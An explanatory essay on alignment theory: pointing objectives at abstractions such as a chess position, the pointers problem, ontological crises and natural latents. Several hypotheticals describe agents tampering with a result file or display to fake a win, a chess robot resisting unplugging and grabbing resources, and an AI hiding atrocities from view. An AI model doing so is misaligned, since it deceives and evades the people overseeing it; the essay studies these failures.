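# Pointing an objective at an abstraction rather than at its many physical encodings

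## How can one board position have many physical encodings?

Many tasks have goals that people state in abstract terms. In chess, the goal is to checkmate the opponent's king. Whether a position is checkmate depends on which pieces stand on which squares, whose turn it is, and which moves the rules allow, not on its physical form. But a position exists in the world only as some physical state, such as carved pieces on a board or bits in a computer file, and it can exist in several of these forms at the same time.

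The designer of an artificial agent, a system that chooses actions to score well on some objective, may want that objective to concern the board position itself. But the agent acts on physical things, and its objective could instead concern one particular board or file, or anything that carries the position. Two questions in the theory of AI alignment are whether a designer can aim an objective at the abstraction, and whether that aim stays well defined once the agent can build physical forms of the position that nobody foresaw. Both draw on older work in the philosophy of mind and of computation.

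### Games as formal systems

The idea that a game does not depend on its equipment can be stated exactly. *Semantic engines*, by the philosopher John Haugeland (1981), describes a formal system as a kind of game in which players move tokens by fixed rules and see which configurations they can reach. To define one, you specify the tokens, the starting position, and the moves that are legal in each position. Often there is also a goal position.

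Haugeland's example is peg solitaire. The board is a cross with 33 slots, and every slot except the centre one starts with a peg in it. The only legal move is to jump a peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty slot and remove the peg that was jumped. The player wins when the only peg left is in the centre.

A system of this kind is digital, in Haugeland's sense, if it meets three conditions. First, it must be self-contained, meaning that only its own tokens, positions and moves make any difference to it. In peg solitaire, the weather and the pegs' colour, weight and price are irrelevant. Politics and courtship fail this condition because almost anything can matter in them. Second, it must be perfectly definite, so that a peg is either in a slot or not, with no borderline cases that call for judgement. Third, it must be finitely checkable, so that a player can tell whether a move is legal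 by checking a finite number of things, such as three slots in a row for a solitaire jump.

If only these things matter, the game could be played with marbles instead of pegs, or with helicopters on a large enough field. Haugeland then describes a game that has no board. The player has two baskets, "start" and "finish", and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. Every domino begins in the start basket except D4, which begins in the finish basket, and the object is to reverse that arrangement. Three dominoes form a triad if they share a letter and have consecutive numerals, or share a numeral and have consecutive letters. On each move, the player switches each domino in a triad to the opposite basket. The move is legal only if exactly one of the three was in the finish basket beforehand, and that one is not the middle domino.

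This is peg solitaire again. The marks on the dominoes are the coordinates of the slots, with letters for the rows and numerals for the columns, and a domino in the start basket corresponds to a filled slot. Take the opening move in which the peg at D2 jumps over D3 and lands in the empty centre, D4. In the basket game the player switches the triad D2, D3, D4:

| | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
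| Peg board before the move | peg | peg | empty |
| Peg board after the move | empty | empty | peg |
| Domino's basket before the move | start | start | finish |
| Domino's basket after the move | finish | finish | start |

Haugeland calls this relation formal equivalence. Two systems are formally equivalent if each position in one has a unique counterpart in the other, the two starting positions are counterparts, and whenever a player can get from position P to position Q in the first system, a player can get from P's counterpart to Q's counterpart in the second. Haugeland adds that this definition is slightly stricter than necessary. The two solitaire games meet it. Each has 33 places with two possible values, so each has 2³³ conceivable arrangements, about 8.6 billion, and the coordinates pair them one to one.

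Chess is a formal system with several kinds of token. Two tokens are of the same kind if the rules treat them alike. In an ornamental set where every pawn is a different figure, they are all still pawns because they all move as pawns. The Open University's *4.1.1 Formal systems*, teaching material based on Haugeland's account, extends this to tokens that are living people, ships at sea or patterns of voltage in a computer.

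### From physical states to positions

The arrangement of pegs is a *task variable*, a quantity defined by the rules of a task. In chess, the board position, the score and the result are task variables. An *encoding* is a physical state or process that realises a value of a task variable, such as pegs in slots or dominoes in baskets. An *encoding map* is a function from physical states to values of the task variable. If W is the set of physical states that an object can be in and P is the set of positions, the map is f: W → P.

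Such a map usually discards a lot of physical detail. As The Open University points out, a knight near the edge of a4 is on a4 just as fully as a knight in the middle, so an enormous number of slightly different physical states map to one position. The map may also be partial, with no value for some states. If a piece stands exactly on the line between a4 and b4, whoever reads the board must either choose one square or make no decision, in which case f is undefined. Likewise, f is undefined if someone has knocked the board to the floor.

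The map is separate from the object, and the object alone does not determine it. Suppose a person looks into the two baskets and wants to know which peg position they encode. Domino D2 could stand for slot D2, which is the natural reading, or it could equally stand for B4, with every other domino shifted round to match, because the cross-shaped board looks the same after a quarter turn. The starting position, the goal and the legal moves all stay the same. Counting the other turns and the mirror images, eight different maps make the baskets a faithful version of peg solitaire, and the dominoes give no reason to prefer one over another.

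A second teaching page, The Open University's *4.1.4 Interpreted automatic formal systems*, has a starker example, which it also credits to Haugeland. A system takes a string of letters and adds more letters to the end, so that "aka" is followed by "ce". Each of its fourteen letters can stand for a digit or an arithmetical operation, and there are more than 87 billion ways to assign them. Under one assignment the line reads 7 + 7, followed by 14. Under another it reads 0 + 0, followed by 24, which is well-formed but false. A third gives a plus sign, a six and a plus sign, which is not arithmetic. Truth helps to narrow down the assignments, since under a good interpretation the added letters should give the right answer to the sum. A chess position has no such outside check, because the pieces do not refer to anything beyond the game.

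Philosophers call a kind of thing *multiply realizable* if it can exist in many physical forms. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, where Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that creatures as different as humans and octopuses can all be in pain, so pain can hardly be identical with any one physical and chemical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces how philosophers soon noticed the same feature in ordinary things that people identify by function, such as mousetraps. Philosophers still disagree about what it means for something physical to realize a kind, and about whether a kind with very different physical forms is one kind at all. But it is hard to dispute that chess can take many physical forms, since people already play it with wooden pieces, on paper and on servers.

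A *latent variable* is a variable in a model that the modeller infers and never observes directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a mathematical paper about when two agents' concepts match, gives the example of a die whose rolls are observable but whose unknown bias is latent. An *ontology* is the set of things and variables in a model. Two agents can predict exactly the same observations yet have different ontologies. One might follow a tournament game in terms of knights, pawns and threats, and the other in terms of carved shapes and their coordinates in centimetres. For an agent that receives camera images of a board, the position is a latent variable, if it appears in the agent's model at all.

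### One game and its four carriers

Suppose an agent plays White in a tournament chess game. Four physical things encode the state of the game: a wooden board with its pieces, the paper scoresheets on which the players write down the moves, a file on the organiser's server, and a display in the hall that shows the result. The players make their moves on the board, while the other three are *records*, encodings that people keep to report a task variable.

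These four carriers do not all encode the same information, and the wooden board, which looks the most complete, leaves out some of the game's history. Under the Laws of Chess that the international chess federation approved for play from January 2023 (FIDE, 2022), two positions are the same only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of piece stand on the same squares, and every piece has the same possible moves. The arrangement of the pieces is not enough to establish the third condition. A player may castle (a joint move of king and rook) only if neither piece has moved before, but a king that has moved and returned to its square looks exactly like one that never moved. The board also doesn't show whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, which may allow the opponent to capture it *en passant*, but only on the very next move. The arrangement therefore has to be combined with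 some of the game's history to determine the position.

A computer file can hold the missing facts explicitly. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation* describes a standard one-line format with six fields. The first gives the placement of the pieces, and the others give the side to move, the castling rights, the square for a possible *en passant* capture, and two move counters. The line does not show whether the same position has come up twice before, which matters because a third occurrence entitles a player to claim a draw. The scoresheets contain no picture of the position, but anyone can replay the moves from the start to work out every position and find any repetitions. The display encodes only the result, such as "1–0" if White has won.

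This game therefore needs a separate encoding map for each carrier, and each map yields a specified task variable. The map for the board also needs information about what happened earlier in the game, which a human player remembers.

### Three objectives that all sound like "win"

Tell the agent to win, and there are at least three things the instruction could mean.

The objective could be defined over positions inside the rules. Let h be the history of the game, meaning the sequence of moves and positions from the start, and let R(h) be +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if White has lost. The objective is then to maximise R(h). An objective like this, whose inputs are all task variables, is *task-scoped*. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, had an objective with just these three values, as Quanta Magazine (2018) reported. The input has to be a history because, under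 the FIDE Laws, checkmate wins the game only if the move that produced it was legal, and the final position alone may not show that. (A player can also win when the opponent resigns or runs out of time, but this example considers only checkmate.) Philosophers call rules like these constitutive, because checkmate would not exist without them.

The objective could instead be defined over one particular record. The agent scores +1 if the server file reads "1–0", 0 if it reads as a draw, and −1 if it reads "0–1". This objective is *world-directed* because its input is a state of the physical world. It is connected to chess only because the people who keep the file habitually record game results in it.

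The third possibility is also world-directed, but names no particular object. The agent scores +1 if anything in the world realises a win for White in this game, whether wood, ink, bits or something else. To evaluate this objective, the agent needs an encoding map whose domain extends well beyond the four carriers. The words "in this game" are needed because, without them, any book of old tournament games would satisfy the objective before the first move.

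Two accounts of chess machines that seem to disagree have different objectives of this sort in mind. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a chess robot whose utility function, the measure of how good it takes an outcome to be, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugged the robot, it would win no more games, so a robot that maximises expected utility would act to prevent the unplugging. It would also gain from money and computing power, and nothing in the utility function penalises robbing a bank to get them. A reply from a research project at Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), called this a major mistake. A chess program searches through a space of chess positions that its designers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space, so tactics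 such as bank robbery are not among its possible moves.

The reply is right about programs like AlphaZero, whose only outputs are chess moves and whose objective depends only on the outcome of a game. But it does not apply to Omohundro's robot, whose utility function counts games that take place in the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems largely grants this. It says that designers who let a chess algorithm's strategies include actions outside the game should expect the tactics Omohundro describes. Likewise, nobody should be surprised when a military drone that has learnt chess kills its opponent. This leaves open the intermediate case of an agent that can act on the whole tournament hall but whose designer wants it to care only about the position.

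The difference between the three objectives never shows in ordinary play, partly because the carriers are linked. A player moves a piece, both players write the move down, and it is copied to the server and shown on the display. These copies stay accurate over a long game because chess is digital. Haugeland explains the advantage by comparing poker chips with spoonfuls of coloured sand. Suppose a blue spoonful is worth a hundred units, a white one is worth one unit, and each measurement can be off by 2 per cent. In a bet of 613 units, the error on the six blue spoonfuls can reach 12 units, four times the value of the three white ones, so there is no point in counting the white ones. With chips, the bet is exactly 613. Similarly, players record a slightly crooked knight as a knight on a4, so the crookedness isn't passed on to later copies.

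The other reason is what the agent can do. If it can only make legal moves on the board, and the copying works, then "1–0" appears in the file and on the display if and only if White checkmates. Every possible course of the game then has the same value under all three objectives. The best move is therefore also the same, and a spectator could watch a thousand such games without learning which objective the agent has.

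This stops being true if the agent has write access to the server. If White is a rook down and about to be mated, changing the file to "1–0" earns the full score on the second objective and nothing on the first. Setting up a spare chess set in the next room, with Black's king in checkmate, does not change the file. Whether it earns anything on the third objective depends on how far the encoding map extends, which the rules for moving the pieces do not determine.

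## Why is naming the abstraction not enough to aim an agent at it?

Suppose the chess agent's designer states the objective as "White should win this game." The agent has a good model of the tournament hall, and one variable in that model may behave just like the board position. The designer still has to specify which variable that is and which facts about the hall determine its value. AI alignment researchers call this kind of difficulty the pointers problem, and they usually discuss it for human values, which are much less clearly defined than chess.

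### Valuing what nobody observes

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains it with a simplified agent that stands in for a human. The agent's model is a set of variables, X, with arrows that show which variables influence which. Its utility function u(X) gives each possible state of the world a number. The agent controls one variable, its action A, and it chooses the action a that maximises

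E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here E is the expected value, the average of u over all the possibilities, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. do(A = a) means that the agent itself sets the action to a, so the average takes into account only the action's effects and ignores what the action might be a sign of.

Most of the variables in X are latent. A person sees the light that reaches their eyes, and from it infers the trees, cars and other people in their model. Most of the things people value are latent too. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. So u takes the true values of latent variables as inputs, but the agent has only estimates of them. The agent may never learn how well it did. For example, someone can hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out.

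The true utility u(X) is different from the agent's estimate of it. Suppose a tournament organiser wants White to win and reads the result from the display. On seeing "1–0", the organiser assigns probability 0.99 to a White win and 0.01 to a loss. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the organiser's estimate is 0.98. But if White has lost and the agent has altered the display, the true utility is −1. An agent built to maximise the organiser's estimate would still rate this outcome as excellent.

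In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures happen not to show it, so the person ranks that world no lower than the others. The person does rank worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but those pictures are usually of news reports, so the AI concludes that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

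Having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead isn't clearly better, because nobody can work out all the consequences of an action, and the person's model of the world may predict some of them wrongly. That model may also lack any concept of the action, as premodern thinkers' models lacked genetic engineering.

All this assumes that u(X) has a true value for the estimate to miss, and sometimes it may not. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that only made the person believe they were happy would have failed, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what success would be. Wentworth concludes that human values have a definite meaning only inside the models that humans use, and that asking whether they are "actually being satisfied" outside those models is a type error. In programming, this means giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square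 root of a word. The function u takes ghosts and trees as inputs, but at its lowest level the world contains only physical states.

The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the first agent's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing will correspond, as with ghosts. A match is more likely for trees, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree yields information about others. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to say exactly when two agents must share a concept in this way. Until someone solves the problem, an AI that wants to help a person will inherit the person's mistakes if it adopts their model, but if it uses its own, the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist there.

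Watching an agent also can't settle what it values. Suppose an agent values some latent variable, and let v(o, a) be its expected utility for each combination of observations o and action a. A second agent values v directly and doesn't care about anything it can't observe. The two agents choose the same actions because they maximise the same numbers. In the tournament, one agent could want White to win while the other wants certain sequences of camera images and moves, and their play would be identical. Their choices might differ if the first agent replaced its model with a better one, because v was calculated from the old model's estimates.

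### Is it only a question of whether the concept exists?

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that two problems had been conflated. The first is finding the variables in an AI's model that match our own, which people can do by describing them in ordinary sentences, since a very capable AI will understand English. The second is making the AI care about those variables, which is a problem of motivation. The commenter imagined talking with an alien at length until both sides agreed on exactly what human happiness is. The alien might still not care about it, which seems a very different problem from believing in ghosts.

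Language models have made the first half of this argument much more plausible than it was in 2020. But Wentworth replied that a matching variable only makes a pointer possible. The designer must still identify the variable and connect the objective to it. Suppose training has taught an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person offers to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still provide a design whose side effects the person discovers only after pressing the button. Similarly, a chess agent could explain castling rights correctly while its objective depends only on the server file.

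The commenter answered that, on this view, a pointer could be almost anything. An English phrase would be enough for an alien that obeys instructions, while another alien might need rewards and punishments, and a third might need brain surgery. Wentworth granted that the methods differ but thought they all involve specifying the target so that nothing else fits. How to make an agent follow the specification is a separate problem. This seems right, and it also means that the commenter's distinction still holds, because an agent can have the concept and lack the motivation.

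The concept may also change after the designer has pointed to it. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an essay on redirecting a trained model towards a chosen concept, predicts that the model would probably do the right things for a while, but that the pointer could generalise in any of several ways as the model learned more abstractions related to the target.

Other readers wondered why the ghosts mattered, since an AI that tries to please nonexistent ghosts wastes a little effort and does no harm. Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the name of the problem, suggested a stronger version, in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by saying that these keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If these people learned that there were no ghosts, they would not know what to do, and they might not trust their own first reactions. An AI could predict those reactions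 correctly and still not have learned what these people would endorse after careful thought.

Demski also distinguished several difficulties that people discuss under one heading. All of them matter because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises hard for the measure (Goodhart's law).

One reason is that people cannot evaluate their values over a whole world, so somebody has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values. The compressed pointer problem is how to give an AI the goal of serving what people want before it knows what that is. Another problem is identifiability, since many different utility functions fit the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this, and that a learner can end up with the exact opposite of the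 right utility function. Manipulation is a separate danger, because an agent whose goal is to give people what they want may find it easier to change what they want.

The difficulty closest to Wentworth's is ontology mismatch, which Demski illustrates with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled only the separate problems might treat them better than any doctor, but it would have no variable called "depression" to reduce. It should neither persuade people that their depression has gone nor go back to their cruder model.

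Wentworth expects that there is a general method for matching the variables of one model with those of another, if the method can report an error for concepts like ghosts, but Demski doubts that people would want a translation imposed from outside. For a concept like depression, Demski thinks the AI should use models that track it well by the person's own standards. These models can be better than the person's own, just as a patient may trust an expert psychiatrist's judgement of the illness over their own. This is an attractive standard for helping people, but it works only where they have some view about what good tracking would be.

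### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent can have the same problem even when the only models involved are its own. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

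One option is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about outcomes in the world. A reward signal is a stand-in for those outcomes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the new model into the old one. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set in the new one. The agent has a utility function U on O₀. If a function φ maps each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it with φ and then applying U, so the new utility function is U∘φ. In de Blanc's version, φ may be uncertain, giving a probability distribution over old states for each new state.

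The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc works with small models in which a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A good φ, together with a rough inverse φ⁻¹ that translates the other way, should let each model simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what action x will do, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

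φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction. The translations should also preserve what the agent expects to see, so that A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and uses a program to search for the pair of translations with the smallest total divergence.

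The test case is an agent in a corridor. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that there are five. The best translation in ten runs of the search was:

| Square in the new model | Counterpart in the old model |
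|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore gives square 5 a utility of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would have wanted. But suppose its goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. That square is both third from the left and second from the right, but in a corridor of five these are squares 3 and 4. The same translation gives square 4 a utility of 1 and square 3 about 0.5, so the agent would choose square 4. The structure of the two models determines this choice, though the goal's author never considered the question and might have chosen differently.

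De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It applies only to a certain class of models, is too slow for large ones, and requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. The translation also loses information, even in this tiny example. If you translate the middle of the five squares into the old model and back, you return to it only about 28 per cent of the time.

### The diamond maximiser

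Perhaps goals like "temperature" or "happiness" are just too vague, and an exact definition would survive a change of model. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, proposed a problem that tests this idea. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. This goal involves no subtle human values. If it is still hard to specify, the complexity of human values can't be the whole reason that alignment is hard. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that it might not be much easier than the real problem.)

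*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes what goes wrong. It starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory inputs. AIXI can tell what each program predicts its webcam will show, because that is the program's output. But if the designer wants diamonds, there is no general way to look inside an arbitrary program and count them. If the designer asks for pictures of diamonds instead, the agent can have such pictures fed to its webcam.

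Imagine a version that considers only universes built out of classical atoms. Its designers know no nuclear physics and take these atoms to be the basic units of matter. Every hypothesis has the same format, and carbon is type 6. The designers can now write a function that counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, and this definition is perfect within the model.

The agent then runs in the real universe, where atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. None of its hypotheses describes this universe directly. The simplest one that fits its observations is that an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent tries to maximise diamond in the universe that contains this computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do. In effect, it cares only about diamond whose carbon atoms have no parts.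 Arbital points out that an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens in them.

A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, and says there was no candidate formula for it. It also takes judgement, because an agent that learns about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. Asking the programmers would help, if the agent can still find them in its new model.

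Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, people who valued X should by default value Y. For example, people who value warmth and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on valuing warmth, and so value that motion. The article treats this as a choice about what to value, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent. It also notes that the default is harder to apply when one word has covered two things, as "heat" covers both the spiciness of chilli peppers and the warmth of a fireplace.

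A commenter on Arbital's article about diamonds accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but thought the article attacked it in a strange way. The commenter argued that the difficulty comes from the toy example, because nobody would build a real system by writing a definition directly into a fixed model of physics. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" meant could, on this view, use the same process to work out what it meant under a new theory. This is a strong objection to the diamond story as a forecast of how AI will fail, and modern systems do learn their concepts. But a learning process also needs something to determine how those concepts apply in cases its experience never covered.

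### What chess makes easier

Much of this trouble disappears for a chess position. Anyone can check the result R(h) by replaying the moves, so checking it doesn't require an amplified version of the players' judgement. The players have agreed to a written definition of checkmate, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. No discovery in physics will change how a knight moves. The essay *Alignment is proven tractable* draws a related contrast when it looks back at AI in 2014, when programmers could write an objective for chess but nobody knew how to write one for human intentions.

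Chess is harder to aim an agent at than diamond in another respect. The definition of diamond specifies a material, so a physicist could examine a stone and say whether it qualifies. The rules for moving the pieces specify no material, so they don't single out any wood, ink or magnetic disk as their subject. The default used for warmth, which is to value Y if X turns out to consist of Y, doesn't help much either, because the position has at least four candidates for Y in the tournament hall and people can always make more.

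In de Blanc's method, applied here, the old model contains only histories of the game and legal moves, and the new one contains the whole hall. The designer must choose a translation φ from states of the hall to histories of the game, so that the agent can maximise R∘φ. This translation is an encoding map with probabilities added. One candidate takes the history from the board and earlier events on it, while another takes it from the server file. In ordinary play both always give the same history, and the old model predicts the new one equally well with either.

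The translation that reads the board and the one that reads the file disagree once the agent edits the file. But de Blanc's method compares models that have the same actions, and the old model has no action for editing the file. The designer could add one and stipulate that it leaves the game unchanged. The translation that reads the file would then predict badly, because it would show a lost game turning into a win when nothing should have changed, and the translation that reads the board would score better. The designer wanted this result, but it follows from the stipulation. The rules of chess include nothing about servers, and before the designer added the action, nothing in the structure of the two models favoured the board.

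The method also gives every state of the hall some counterpart in the game, so if somebody knocks the board over, φ still returns a distribution over histories. It might be better to return nothing, as Wentworth's version with error reports would. The method does better with the spare chess set in the next room, which shows Black in checkmate. That set doesn't respond to the moves in the game, so a translation that relied on it would predict badly. But the agent could build a set that copies every move from the tournament board. A translation that read this copy would predict the game as well as one that read the original, until the agent disconnected the copy and moved its pieces by hand.

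## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to be available to another?

De Blanc's method compares two models that can both be inspected, but designers can usually inspect only their own. The agent's model may be a neural network they can't read, and a future agent's model doesn't exist yet. So it would help designers to know, from their own model alone, which of their concepts any other good model must also contain.

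According to John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many of one agent's concepts will be available to another. An abstraction is a fairly small summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic's essay, describes an abstraction as natural if very different kinds of mind are likely to use it. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that nobody has taught about trees might still arrive at a concept of a tree much like ours.

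Two theories can agree on every observation and have nothing in common internally, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. This is an old reason to doubt that one agent's concepts must be available to another. Wentworth and Lorell accept that such cases are possible but think they are rare. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before they heard it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar ones, though how similar has to be measured.

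This is evidence that concepts often carry over, but it doesn't show whether a particular one will. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for a condition that an agent could check in its own model and that would guarantee that a concept carries over.

### Two agents who make the same predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both can observe two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or one region at two times. Alice explains these observations with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob explains them with Λᴮ, which Alice knows nothing about.

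The agents must agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and they must assign the same probability to every combination of values. They may disagree about anything else they observe. Each agent's latent must also explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other once you know its value:

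P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | Λ = λ) × P(X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ)

For example, the early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help you predict the later ones, because they are evidence about the bias. If somebody tells you the bias, the early rolls are no further help.

The other condition is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each of them alone is enough to determine it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

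Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant over small patches of the picture, since any patch of the frame reveals it.

A variable can satisfy either condition without the other. The die's bias mediates between single rolls, but you can't work it out from one roll. You can work out the bicycle's colour from either of two patches of the photograph, but it might not mediate between them, because they also have the same lighting. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk. Once you know it, learning the exact motions in one chunk gives you almost no further information about those in the other.

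"Almost" matters because interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is your uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is your average remaining uncertainty about Λ once you know X₁. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε. Mediation holds to within ε if the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is at most ε. This is the average number of bits you still learn about X₂ from X₁ when you already know Λ. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the latent mediates perfectly.

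### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem concerns two variables, M and R, that may come from completely different models. If M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M.

To see why, suppose M did not determine R. Then for some value of M, R could still be, say, either red or blue. X₁ alone reveals which it is, and so does X₂ alone. But M mediates, so with its value fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, like two separate coin tosses. X₁ would therefore sometimes indicate red while X₂ indicated blue, which is impossible because both reveal the same R. So each value of M allows only one value of R.

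Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that M must carry all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and that R is part of this shared information.

In the approximate version, the errors simply add up:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The derivation splits the uncertainty about R given M into the part that learning X₁ would leave and the part it would remove. The part left is at most H(R | X₁). The part removed is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ and R together when M is already known. That information includes at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) about X₂ and, once X₂ is also known, at most H(R | X₂) more about R.

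Let N be a natural latent. It is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes N the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every redundant variable, which makes N the largest redundant variable. N therefore captures everything that X₁ and X₂ share and nothing else. If N′ is another natural latent over the same observables, N and N′ determine each other, so they can differ only in their labels, as a temperature in Celsius differs from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. If the two are approximate natural latents, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

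### The translation theorem

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent is. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

One direction follows at once. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's determines Alice's. (Alice's latent can be computed from X₁, so it has a value in Bob's model even if Bob has never thought of it.)

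For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂ because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent, which already satisfied the mediation condition, therefore also satisfies the redundancy condition. The same argument works when the conditions hold only approximately.

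If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he simply remembers what he saw in one place and uses it to predict what he will see in another. His predictions are still as good as Alice's, so a guarantee that covers all good predictors has to cover him. If Alice knew more about Bob, for example that he had very little memory, she might be able to rule out this possibility and translate more of her concepts.

The theorem helps with some ontological crises, such as the one de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent faces. If the old theory predicted two chunks of gas correctly, and the new theory's variables explain everything that connects those chunks, then the new variables determine the temperature, so the agent can still evaluate its goal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same test to identify which of their concepts are likely to survive the next theory.

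They also argue informally that many systems will use natural latents where they exist. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and can pass only a little information between the two, will tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track redundant variables. Both constraints favour natural latents. This argument supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it is not part of the theorem, which would be true even if natural latents were very rare.

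The theorem guarantees only that some function takes Bob's latent to Alice's. Bob's latent may contain much else, and he may have no word for the part that matches. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't give Bob any reason to care about Alice's concept once he has it.

### Two thousand coin flips

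Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example of the main theorem. Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. X₁ is the first batch of flips and X₂ is the second.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because Carol can calculate it exactly from the first batch and, unless the coin is very close to fair, can also predict it from the second. When she predicts it from the second batch, her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits.

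A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is about 6 per cent. Carol's uncertainty is then close to one bit, so her average uncertainty over all cases is roughly 0.06 bits.

The mediation error is zero. If we allow a redundancy error of 0.058 bits for each batch, then by the theorem the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave improving this bound to the reader. Carol computed the median from the first batch, so the redundancy error for that batch is actually zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits. Without any flips or knowledge of the bias, the uncertainty about the median would be one bit.

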